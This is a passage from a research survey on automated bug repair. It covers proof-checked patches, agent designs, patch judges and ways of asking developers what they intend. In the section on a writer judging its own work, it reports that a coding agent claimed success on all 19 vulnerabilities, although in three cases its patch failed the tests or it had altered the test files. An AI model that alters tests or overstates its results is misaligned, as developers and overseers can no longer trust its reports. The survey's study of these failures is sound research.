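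RegVer, the tool that Charalambous and colleagues built for C programs, can also ignore changes that don't affect a caller. In their example, a function should trim both the width and height of a box, but the old version trims only the width. One caller reads only the width. A language model writes a contract for the old function, consisting of a precondition, a postcondition and a list of what the function may modify. The contract specifies the width but leaves the height open. A model checker confirms that the old function obeys the contract, then checks that the new function gives the same width. If the language model writes a false contract, the first check rejects it.

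The researchers tried RegVer on 272 pairs of small but difficult programs. Without contracts, it reached a verdict on 70 pairs and never declared two programs equivalent when they weren't. The other 202 runs timed out or hit an error. With contracts written by Claude Opus 4.8, it reached 105 verdicts, but 40 of these were false alarms according to the benchmark's labels, some of which were wrong. There is good reason to believe RegVer when it reports that two versions are equivalent, but it often can't decide.

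RegVer also counts the old code as right if it committed no safety error, such as an overflow or a bad memory access. The buggy `larger`, which always returned `a`, had no such error, so RegVer would treat its wrong answers as behaviour to preserve and report the fix as a regression. The guarantee also doesn't cover a patch that makes a function run forever. *DeepDiff* (2026) has the same goal but doesn't use proof. It looks for differences between the old and patched programs on inputs that don't trigger the vulnerability, which can reveal a regression but can't rule one out.

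Models can write equivalence proofs, and a checker catches mistakes that a reader would probably miss. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 two versions of a program that draws a fractal. Opus correctly answered that they were equivalent, but wrongly claimed in its argument that the variables x and y match at the start of every pass through the outer loop. One version resets them at the end of a pass and the other at the start of the next, so in one run they were (0, 0) in the first program and (5, 0) in the second. To write a proof the checker would accept, Opus had to replace this claim with an invariant that treats the first pass, the later passes and the end of the loop separately.

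Across five models and 200 tasks, the checker accepted 56.4% of first attempts. Feedback from the checker raised this to 79.7% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for Opus. When asked to judge single claims from their own proofs, the models agreed with the solver 98.8% of the time, but they accepted 27 of the 411 claims that it refuted. The programs were short, with at most 86 statements in a pair. When a model left a claim about a loop to the solver, the solver unrolled the loop only a limited number of times, which gives a weaker guarantee than an invariant.

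### Producing the specification, code and proof together

Brun and colleagues want to automate the whole process. Their system would elicit requirements from users, generate formal specifications from them, and then synthesise code and proofs that the code meets the specifications. A failed proof could lead to a change in the code or the specification. In 2025, they thought this could be achieved in five to ten years.

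They see bug fixing as a good place to start, because a patch is smaller than a whole system and the existing program already supplies part of the specification. They also suggest that proof could make it less important to keep patches small. Angelix and ExtractFix favored small changes because they had little other guidance about what to preserve. If a machine can recheck every unchanged specification after each patch, a larger and cleaner fix becomes less risky.

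Most existing code has no specifications to recheck. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes contracts and loop invariants for C programs. One agent plans which functions and loops need them, and a second writes them. The verifier Frama-C then tries to prove that the code satisfies them, and a third agent repairs any that fail. A weak contract on one function can make it impossible to prove the contracts of functions that call it, so the third agent can also go back and strengthen earlier contracts.

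A fourth agent looks for contracts that are true but too weak to be useful. In one test, it has the verifier try to prove, from the contract alone, that two calls to a function with the same inputs return the same result. If the contract for the midpoint requires only that lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, then for lo = 3 and hi = 8, one call could return 4 and the other 7. The proof therefore fails, which shows that the contract is incomplete, but it succeeds with the exact postcondition.

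Ma and colleagues tested SpecAgent, using DeepSeek-V4, on 50 programs from 14 real projects. 96.8% of the specifications it wrote were correct, and they covered 89.0% of the reference specifications at full strength. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as accurate, at 96.1%, but covered only 82.4%. On a separate set of 811 properties, SpecAgent's contracts were enough to prove 604, compared with 523 for Codex. SpecAgent proved all 140 properties of a parser for security certificates, but only 109 of 239 for a small operating-system component. Most of the properties from real projects concerned the absence of runtime errors, which is a narrower goal than correct behaviour.

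"Correct" here means that the code satisfies the contract. SpecAgent bases its contracts on the existing code, so if that code has a bug that causes no runtime error, the contract may describe the bug. Its contracts are therefore more useful for the second obligation, where the old behaviour is the standard, than for working out what a fix should do.

### What a proof still assumes

The midpoint fix could go wrong in practice even with a valid proof:

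| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The specification is right. | Some caller uses negative numbers. With lo = −2,000,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000, the old sum was 0, but the new subtraction overflows. |
| The models of called libraries are accurate. | A library function reports a list as longer than it is, so the search reads past the end. |
| The compiler is correct. | It translates the proved source code into faulty machine code. |
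| The deployed code matches the verified code. | Somebody proves `(lo + hi) / 2` correct in a language with unlimited integers, then ships it in C. |

A wrong specification is the most serious of these, because the checker can't detect it. If the precondition leaves out inputs that real callers use, the proof is valid but the patch is still unsafe. Libraries raise a similar problem, because a verifier often can't analyse a library's code and relies on a contract somebody has written for that library. A verified compiler such as CompCert deals with much of the third risk, though few projects use one.

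In work on agents, it is easy to overlook that the verified code may not be the code that is deployed. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a task in which an agent has to write a small Python program, with a proof that it behaves as an issue requires, and a separate patch to the real repository. The verifier checks only the small program, while tests check the patch, so the proof gives no guarantee about the code that users would run.

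The checker could also have a bug, but trusting it is a much smaller assumption than trusting a language model. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) presents a system whose guarantees depend on the kernels of Rocq and Frama-C and hold regardless of what the model writes.

### Is proof too expensive?

The usual objection to machine-checked proof is the effort it takes. In *Position*, Mitchell and Shaaban (2025) support formal verification of code written by language models, but warn that specifications take more work to write and maintain as developers change the code more quickly. They add that verification has to keep pace with development.

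Writing the proofs now takes far less effort. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs of 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a Coq library for reasoning about concurrent programs, and kept the statements. Proving one of these lemmas can take an expert hours or days. Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding agent Claude Code, proved all of them in about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes each on average. It proved 79.2% on the first attempt, and the hardest took 4.7 hours. It also proved all 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries that the researchers tried.

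The agent's proof had to pass the kernel's check, and the researchers' software also blocked the agent from assuming the goal as an axiom, deleting a lemma, or using `Admitted`, a Coq command that accepts a statement without proof. After each failure, the software returned the exact step that went wrong and what remained to prove, and the agent could retry up to thirty times.

Iris is public, so the original proofs may have been in Opus's training data. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial cases, Opus's proofs differed from the originals. They also gave it 72 lemmas that had no Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean, and it proved them all in under two hours. Experts had already chosen the definitions and broken the problem into lemmas, which is a bigger limitation because somebody proving a new patch correct has to do that too.

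Agents are also starting to find the lemmas, as the system in *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* does for C programs. Its average cost, including the search for lemmas, was about $0.48 per query on one benchmark and $1.20 on a harder one, and the average proof took under three minutes. A program can produce many queries, but proving them this way is still cheap compared with an expert's time.

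Language models often fail to produce machine-checked proofs, and their success depends heavily on how they are used. In *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026), six open-weight models had one attempt at each theorem and no feedback, and the best proved 12%. *ProofCoder* (2026) describes an agent that works with the proof assistant while writing a proof, which raised the success rate on program-verification tasks from 47% to 60% at about half the cost of the previous best system. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) reports solving every problem on two of five benchmarks by choosing more carefully which open goals to spend money on.

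Later patches add to the proof work, since changing verified code can break its proof. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that updates the proofs along with the code when it repairs a compiler. Writing the specification is harder to automate, and *SWE-Proof* (2026), which attaches machine-checked proofs to real Python issues, identifies it as the main unsolved problem.

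## The case for relying on strong agents and execution alone

If writing the specification is the hardest part of a proof, one option is to skip that step. An agent built on a strong model can already read the issue, the code and the documentation, build the program, and run as many tests and attacks as its budget allows. On this view, better models, working builds and more execution will improve patches more than adding a separate step to derive a property.

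### Why a derived property may be redundant

AutoCodeSherpa and BRIEF both have a language model read the available evidence and write a property describing what is wrong or what the program should do. The agent that writes the patch can read the same evidence, so the property gives it no new information about the developer's intent. If the property is right, a strong model's patch would probably have satisfied it anyway, and if it is wrong, it can mislead the agent or cause a good patch to be rejected. AutoCodeSherpa's tests rejected 19 of 151 correct patches. Using a property adds work in both cases.

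This argument doesn't apply to a property that a developer writes, because that property adds information. It also doesn't account for a solver's ability to check a formula on every input, whereas an agent can run the code on only some of them.

The closest experiment concerns tests that agents write for themselves. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, ran four models on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They told two of the models to write new test files and the other two not to, then compared the results with runs under the usual instructions:

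| Model | New instruction | Issues resolved, before and after | Change in input text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359, 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371, 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317, 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300, 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in resolved issues was statistically significant. Under the usual instructions, GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of the issues and Kimi did so for 97.6%, yet GPT-5.2 resolved more issues.

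A self-written test resembles a derived property, since both are a model's own statement of what the code should do. But Chen and colleagues warn that they have not shown the two conditions to be equally effective, and Kimi's true loss could be as large as 6.4 percentage points. The agents could also run the project's existing tests. The new files contained more statements that printed values than checked them, so the agents were often using them to inspect the program rather than to specify what it should do.

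There is also evidence that flawed checks can help. According to *REAgent* (2026), only 13.0% of the tests a model wrote without guidance were correct, meaning they reproduced the bug and passed on the developers' fix. With REAgent's method, the average ranged from 23.4% to 46.4%, rising with more iterations, and the imperfect tests still improved the agent's results.

BRIEF provides the best evidence against redundancy, since RepairAgent made far more correct repairs from a plan than from the raw evidence behind it. A stronger model might interpret that evidence just as well without a separate step, but that prediction could turn out to be false.

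### Does the model matter more than the system around it?

Most repair systems surround the model with hand-designed structure. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng et al., 2026) compared four designs on 19 vulnerabilities in Java programs. The vulnerabilities came from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help.

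In the fixed workflow, a program picks out suspicious functions, prompts a model to rewrite them, tests the result and repeats these steps after a failure. The single agent chooses which specialized tools to use for searching, editing and testing. The multi-agent system divides the work among agents that retrieve code, diagnose the cause, plan, write and test a fix, and study failures. The fourth design is Claude Code, a general coding agent that can use the command line and write its own scripts to explore code.

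The last two columns below give medians for successful repairs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out vulnerabilities that fewer than two configurations repaired:

| Design | Repaired with GPT-5, out of 19 | Repaired with Sonnet 4.5, out of 19 | Tokens per repair | Minutes per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 37,000 | 12 |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 95,000 | 9 |
| Multi-agent | 13 | 8 | 111,000 | 8 |
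| Claude Code | not tested | 16 | 179,000 | 6 |

Tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, largely determine the price. Claude Code typically used the most tokens but was also the quickest. Xu and colleagues attribute its steady running times to having no built-in requirement to validate every patch exhaustively, which saves time but also lets mistakes through. The multi-agent system's cost depended heavily on the bug. With GPT-5, the system made five agent calls for the simplest repairs and 60 for the hardest.

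These results favour giving a strong model general tools and few instructions about how to proceed. They are less informative about derived properties, because none of the four designs computes one. The closest is the multi-agent system's diagnosis step, where an agent reports in prose which conditions the program appears to violate. That system did best of the three specialised designs with GPT-5 and worst with Sonnet 4.5. The sample is also small, and every system received the code change that introduced the bug. A repair counted if it stopped the crash and passed the tests, so the 16 repairs are only plausible patches.

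Xu and colleagues conclude that architecture and the depth of iteration matter more than the model alone. Team Atlanta, which built one of the top three systems in the competition, puts more emphasis on the model. Its *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a trial of ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the AIxCC final, using the versions available in February. Each agent ran with its default settings and had three attempts per crash. After a failed attempt, it received the error output from the build, the tests or the rerun of the crashing input. The researchers then read all 630 patches.

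The best combinations of agent and model fixed about 45 of the 63 crashes correctly, and the weakest fixed about 36. A year earlier, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 produced the clearest improvement. Changing the agent usually changed the total by only a few patches, and GitHub's Copilot often did better with another company's model than that company's own agent did. But each combination ran only once, so small differences between models or agents could be due to chance.

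The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things. Team Atlanta compared general agents, which are much alike. Xu and colleagues compared a general agent with more restrictive designs, using two models of similar age. Together, the studies suggest that a restrictive design can hold a strong model back, but that the choice among agents matters little once the model has general tools. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that general agents outperformed specialised AIxCC systems running on the same model.

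Access to the right code and a working build also matters. In an earlier round of the competition, Team Atlanta ran an agent 20 times on a bug in the web server Nginx, and only 5 patches compiled. After the team added two missing type definitions to the prompt, 18 did. A patch that compiles may still be incorrect, but an agent can't test one that doesn't compile.

### Arguing for a patch without running it

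Some projects are hard to build, and running tests for thousands of patches is expensive. Meta researchers Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, ask whether a model can judge patches by reading alone. Their method, semi-formal reasoning, gives the model a form to fill in, which they call a certificate. To compare two patches, the model has to write:

1. A definition of equivalence, which is that both patches pass and fail the same tests.
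2. Premises that state what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, a trace through the code that explains why it will pass or fail with each patch.
4. A counterexample if the patches differ, or a reason why none exists.
5. A conclusion that follows from the definition.

The model can search the repository but can't run its code. One of the examples comes from Django, where two patches were meant to print the last two digits of early years:

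```
format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # patch 1
'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # patch 2
```

For the year 476, both patches seem to give 76. Without the form, a model treated `format` as Python's built-in function and classified the patches as equivalent. With the form, it had to trace the call and found that the same file defines another function named `format`, which expects a date. Patch 1 passes it a number and crashes.

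With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, the form improved accuracy on two sets of patches:

| Patches | Ordinary reasoning | Semi-formal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 170 pairs chosen to be difficult | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| 200 patches by an agent, each compared with the developers' fix | 87.0% | 93.0% |

On the difficult pairs, the judge took about 28 steps on average instead of 10. It could read the tests in both experiments, and Ugare and Chandra report no accuracy figures for a judge that couldn't. This gap is serious because a new bug often comes with no such test, and there is no developers' fix to compare against. Equivalence here means the same test results, so even a perfect judge would recognise only plausible patches.

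*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) describes DeskCheck, which needs neither a test nor a reference fix. The agent derives inputs from the issue and reasons through how its patch would handle them. This could be useful when the code can't be run, but the model then both chooses the inputs and predicts what the code does with them.

A certificate of this kind is an argument rather than a proof, because no machine checks that its premises are true or that each step follows. A model could wrongly state as a premise that `format` is the built-in function, fill in every other field correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. A proof kernel would reject any step it couldn't derive. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that leave the verdict to a language model from proof-carrying code, where an untrusted producer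 supplies a certificate and a small checker verifies it.

More detail doesn't guarantee a better argument either. When asked whether a check in a program was necessary, Opus traced five functions, found a case that seemed to need the check and said yes. It missed that later code already handled the case. Checking the reasoning can catch some of these mistakes. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2026), a talk at the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes using program analysis tools to verify an agent's reasoning on 20 questions about equivalence. The tools caught 6 of the agent's 8 wrong judgements.

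### When the writer is also the judge

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewing model normally catches 80% of wrong patches. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the writer's, 4 wrong patches get through. But all 20 might get through if the same model does both jobs and misreads each issue the same way both times.

The 93% accuracy in Ugare and Chandra's experiment doesn't measure this risk, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the patches and Opus judged them. Xu and colleagues offer limited direct evidence. Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but in three cases the patched program failed the tests or the agent had altered the test files. When fixing an endless loop in the server software ZooKeeper, Claude Code concluded that its first edit was enough and stopped before testing the patch against every known attack.

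Execution is a good way to catch mistakes about what code does. Running patch 1 on the year 476 produces an error whatever the writer and the judge believe about `format`. Execution also let P2Patch use one model as both attacker and patcher, because the model couldn't simply approve its own patch.

Execution doesn't reveal a mistake about what the code should do if the patch and the test share it. If a model thinks that a buffer should hold eight items when the developer wanted nine, it may write a patch that rejects the ninth and a test that expects the rejection. The test will pass even though the patch is wrong. A formal property derived by the same model could contain the same mistake, so this is a reason to prefer derived properties only if a person reads them.

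Several researchers try to make the second review of a patch more independent. A prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tells the agent to work out the correct result from the issue before it looks at its patch again. The prompt warns that wrong patches most often survive review when the reviewer takes the expected answer from the current code. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, which reconstructs a chain of reasoning from the issue to the intended repair, requires evidence for each step, and then checks whether the patch carries out that repair.

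Another option is to use several models. Team Atlanta had different agents write patches, then had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among the patches that passed the automatic checks. The chosen patches were correct at least as often as those of the best single agent, and three candidates per bug worked about as well as more. Choosing among candidates helps only if at least one of them is correct.

### Results that would favour or count against this view

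The best test would give one strong model the same bugs, tools and budget with and without derived properties, and have people judge the patches without knowing which ones were made with the properties. If the patches were equally good, the properties would be redundant for that model. The case for relying on agents alone would also be stronger if the properties mainly helped weak models. If the strongest models kept producing better patches with the properties, that would be evidence against relying on agents alone, especially if the properties exposed wrong patches that the agent's own tests and attacks had missed.

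One recent result is some evidence against this view. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports training a model to write both a small verified program and a patch to the real repository. With help from a second model specialised in verification, the share of issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% during training. Without that help, it rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, a change that couldn't be distinguished from chance. The patches were judged with hidden tests, so better verification seems to have accompanied better patches. But the two runs ended less than four points apart, and the model wrote specifications in both, so neither run relied on execution alone.

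More compute may not be enough either. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per vulnerability, the share that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol solved rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Extra execution probably has to target the patch's weak points, as P2Patch's attacks did.

The trend in wrong patches is more favourable. Among patches that passed the automatic checks in Team Atlanta's comparison, about 38% were wrong in 2025, compared with about 20% for the best combinations in February 2026. If that share keeps falling towards zero, derived properties will have few wrong patches left to catch. Team Atlanta calls patches that stop the input from crashing the program only "likely correct", because a patch can also do this by wrapping the program's entry point in code that suppresses every error.

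## The case for asking people what they intended

A patch that suppresses every error is usually a bad fix, but occasionally it is what the developer wants. For example, the software behind a museum display may be meant to keep running whatever happens. Reading or running the code can't establish whether the developer wants this, because both show only what the program does, and the people responsible for the program decide what it should do.

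Every method so far sometimes leaves open what the program should do instead of the buggy behaviour, whether the method relies on a crash condition, a proof that the fix preserves correct behaviour, or a bug report. A stronger model may guess better in such cases, but it is still guessing. If so, agents most need an easy and accurate way to ask people what they intended.

### From a vague request to a checkable one

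Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the central problem for reliable AI-written code is intent formalization, which means translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. For example, a user may ask for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may expect [1, 2, 3, 4], while another expects [1, 3, 4] because 2 appeared twice. A language model typically writes code for the first reading, and the code looks right, but only the user can say whether it does what they meant.

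Specifications range from tests, which take little effort but cover only some cases, through assertions to logical formulas that a verifier can check for every input. At the far end, a team describes the required behaviour in a language designed for one kind of task, and a tool generates correct code from the description. A system called 3DGen has produced verified parsers for 20 network formats this way. Lahiri recommends matching the effort to the reliability needed, starting with a few tests at the points where a request is most ambiguous.

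A machine can partly check the quality of a specification before anyone writes the code, using a few inputs whose right answers are known. The specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all the right answers, and its completeness is the share of altered versions of those answers that it rejects. For example, a user wants [1, 3, 4] from an input in which only 1, 3 and 4 appear exactly once. The specification "every number in the result appears exactly once in the input" accepts that answer and rejects [1, 2, 3, 4], but it is incomplete because it also accepts [1, 3]. Adding "every number that appears exactly once in the input is in the result" makes it reject [1, 3] too.

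Somebody still has to supply the right answers, so Lahiri wants systems to get as many correct specifications as possible from each question they ask the user. For a bug fix, the specification also has to cover the existing behaviour that the fix should preserve. Lahiri lists this as an open problem, and most of the evidence so far comes from small, self-contained functions.

### How TiCoder asks

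*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a system that asks the user about one small example at a time:

1. The user describes a function in words.
2. A language model writes a batch of candidate programs and a batch of candidate tests, some of them wrong.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
4. It scores each test by dividing the smaller of two numbers, the programs that pass and the programs that fail, by the larger. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, and a test that they all pass scores 0.
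5. It shows the user the test with the highest score and asks whether the result is right. The user can answer yes, no or "undefined", which means that the function isn't supposed to handle that input.
6. After a yes, TiCoder discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards the ones that pass.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 up to a set number of times, then returns the approved tests and a ranked list of the remaining programs.

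In a second version, a user who rejects a test also supplies the correct result.

The same procedure could work for a bug fix. Suppose a program copies usernames into a buffer with room for 15 characters, and a longer name overwrites the memory after it. An agent writes four patches, all of which prevent the overflow:

| Patch | Given a 20-character name | Given a 15-character name |
|---|---|---|
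| A | Rejects it | Stores it in full |
| B | Rejects it | Rejects it |
| C | Stores the first 15 characters | Stores it in full |
| D | Stores the first 14 characters | Stores the first 14 characters |

A test with a five-character name scores 0, since every patch handles it correctly. A test that expects an error for a 20-character name splits the patches two and two, so it scores 1. The developer would see a question like this:

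> Someone signs up with a 20-character name. Should the program reject it with an error?

A yes eliminates C and D. If the developer then confirms that the program should store a 15-character name in full, only A remains. The choice between rejecting and truncating also matters for security. If the program truncates names, two people with different names could have the same stored name, and one might get into the other's account.

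The developer might instead want a larger buffer. The right answer is then no, which eliminates A and B but leaves two patches that are also wrong. In TiCoder's second version, the developer could answer "store all 20 characters". This would eliminate all four patches, so the agent would have to write another. The answers also cover only names of 15 and 20 characters. To cover other lengths, the agent could state the general rule, "reject any name longer than 15 characters", and have a solver check the patch against it.

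### Results from TiCoder and its successors

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried TiCoder with 15 Python programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 came from academia. For each of three short tasks, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty programs, and the researchers added a correct one. Participants had to find the correct program, with a different assistant for each task:

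| Measure | No questions | Yes-or-no questions | User supplies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged correctly | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% and both reductions in mental load were statistically significant, but the other differences in accuracy and time were not. The experiment used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, but it mainly measured people's ability to answer questions, which doesn't depend on the model. A more important limitation is that the researchers chose tests that would each eliminate one or two faulty programs, and an agent might not find such useful tests by itself.

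How a question was asked also mattered. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. Such a mistake makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so users need to be able to skip a question.

Formal analysis can help find a good question to ask. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes how Amazon's coding tool does this. A language model translates each written requirement into logic several times, and an SMT solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If a few different readings dominate, the solver finds a situation in which the two most common ones give different results, and the tool turns that situation into a question with two options. For the requirement "remove the record", the question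 is whether the record should be deleted or kept in storage but hidden from users. The user never sees the logic. However, *Requirements analysis* reports no user study, and Kiro also lets users leave the choice to a language model, which can't determine what they intended.

There is some evidence that questions help with current agents. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a website for managing conference papers. Each programmer used Claude Code for one feature and Aporia for another, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Aporia asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether to hide reviewers' names from authors, and keeps the answers in a list that the programmer can edit. Afterwards, the programmers described from memory the rules their code enforced. With Claude Code, 12.1% of the rules they described conflicted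 with the code, compared with 4.7% with Aporia. One programmer believed that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could open the papers.

The tasks were deliberately open-ended, and Kasibatla and colleagues don't claim that the method suits bug fixing. The username bug involves a real choice about behaviour, but many bug fixes don't, and for those a question would waste the developer's time.

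### Programmers with a prover and a language model

Having a specification doesn't remove the need for human judgement. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to fix nine faulty programs. The programs were in Eiffel, which has built-in preconditions and postconditions like Dafny's, and a verifier called AutoProof checked each attempted fix against them. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random. After four dropouts, 10 participants could consult GPT-4o mini and 15 had no AI help. The researchers counted correct and incorrect solutions, measured the time spent on each task, and watched about 50 hours of screen recordings.

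The group without AI solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions than the group with it, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Nobody with AI help solved the hardest task, repairing a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list. The model helped novices, but experienced programmers did somewhat better without it.

The recordings suggest why. Sometimes the model suggested a plausible but wrong fix, AutoProof rejected it, and the programmer kept trying to make it work, which Huang and colleagues call a hallucination loop. The most successful users gave the model the verifier's output, then judged and adapted its suggestions. Others were already convinced of a cause, such as a faulty specification, and this steered the model in the wrong direction.

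In one task, the specification itself was wrong. A precondition for a clock allowed the hour to be 24, which conflicted with another condition that required it to be below 24. AutoProof could detect the conflict, but if both conditions had allowed 24, it would have found none.

The study was too small for a detailed statistical analysis, and GPT-4o mini is much weaker than the models of late 2026, so the result is limited evidence about whether AI helps with debugging now. The study also didn't test whether people can say what they want, because the specifications already existed. But it showed that a reliable check on each attempt doesn't stop people from wasting time on bad ones.

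### What developers say they want

Developers are willing to answer some questions, but not many. *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (Noller and Gao, 2021) surveyed 103 software practitioners about automated repair, before coding agents were in use. Of these, 72% were willing to review generated patches, but the same share would look at no more than five before losing interest. About 58% were willing to say whether generated tests were right or wrong, usually for no more than ten tests. Asked how they would like to work with a repair tool, 71 of the 103 described little interaction after the initial input, and three wanted a lot.

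Survey respondents also said what would increase their trust in a patch. Additional tests came first, at 93%, followed by logical constraints at 70% and program assertions at 68%. Answering the tool's questions came last, at 59%. To check a patch, 85% wanted to know where the fault and the fix were. In free-text answers, the most common request for other evidence was a summary of the fix that explained the cause of the bug, though only ten people asked for one.

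Coding agents have since given developers more to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The sample wasn't representative, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The most common reason for stepping in, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Many also wanted an agent to pause and check with them when instructions were ambiguous (57%) or when it was changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%). These answers support asking about intent, at least when the stakes are high.

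Many developers distrust AI-written code but don't check it thoroughly. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools and nearly half of those users didn't trust the output. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99.1% had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses 527 accounts from researchers who write code. Over half described running the AI's code to check it, but few mentioned automated tests or another person's review. The less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves.

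### Can people answer correctly?

Asking people about a specification is useful only if they can tell a right one from a wrong one. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about as good as guessing. They were equally confident in both cases.

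One function returned the numbers two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but a faulty postcondition required [1, 1]. Explanations in English did not improve people's accuracy overall. Poor explanations made people less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. So when a tool explains its patches to developers, a wrong explanation may make them trust a wrong patch.

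Experts make such mistakes too. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers had labelled a specification for a similar function as strong. The specification required the result to contain only numbers found in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies those conditions, even when the lists share numbers. An automated completeness check found the gap.

People may judge a concrete example more accurately than a postcondition. In one of Fakhoury and colleagues' tasks, the function was supposed to accept only lowercase words joined by an underscore. TiCoder proposed a test in which the function accepted "Hello_world", and everyone who got the yes-or-no question rejected it. Only about five people saw that question, so this is weak evidence. Examples are plausibly easier to check because people only have to compare one result with what they want, rather than work out what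 a postcondition requires for every input. A solver can do the harder job of finding an example that distinguishes between the possible readings.

People may also approve whatever they see. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of the others. The habit may carry over to questions about intent, though answering these is a different task from approving a command. One user of Aporia admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

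Better wording might help, since users can't just answer yes to a question like "Should the program reject the name or shorten it?" Kiro also offers two options, but option A always keeps the requirement as it is, so a user who clicks A by habit approves text that nobody has thought about.

Lack of time is easier to deal with, because an agent can limit its questions to cases where its candidate patches behave differently. If every question splits the candidates evenly, ten answers are enough to pick one patch out of 1,024. But this assumes that at least one candidate is right. If the agent has misread the issue and all its patches reject long names, it won't ask the developer whether they should, because the patches don't differ on that point. Kasibatla and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that their system may fail to ask about an important decision.

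### Is a property easier to review than a patch?

Researchers often assume that properties are easier to review than patches. Wang and Huang, for example, propose that developers review Prometheus's scenarios instead of patches, but they base this on the scenarios being short, not on an experiment. A direct test would give some reviewers a set of patches and others the matching properties, then measure how many mistakes each group caught and how long it took.

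The available studies measure something else. *Viverra* (2026) reports that people answered questions about C programs more accurately when the code came with verified assertions. But the researchers wrote each question about one of those assertions, which gave an advantage to the people who saw them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in formal specification rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Those ratings are opinions and don't measure accuracy, and Kaufman and Murali's participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

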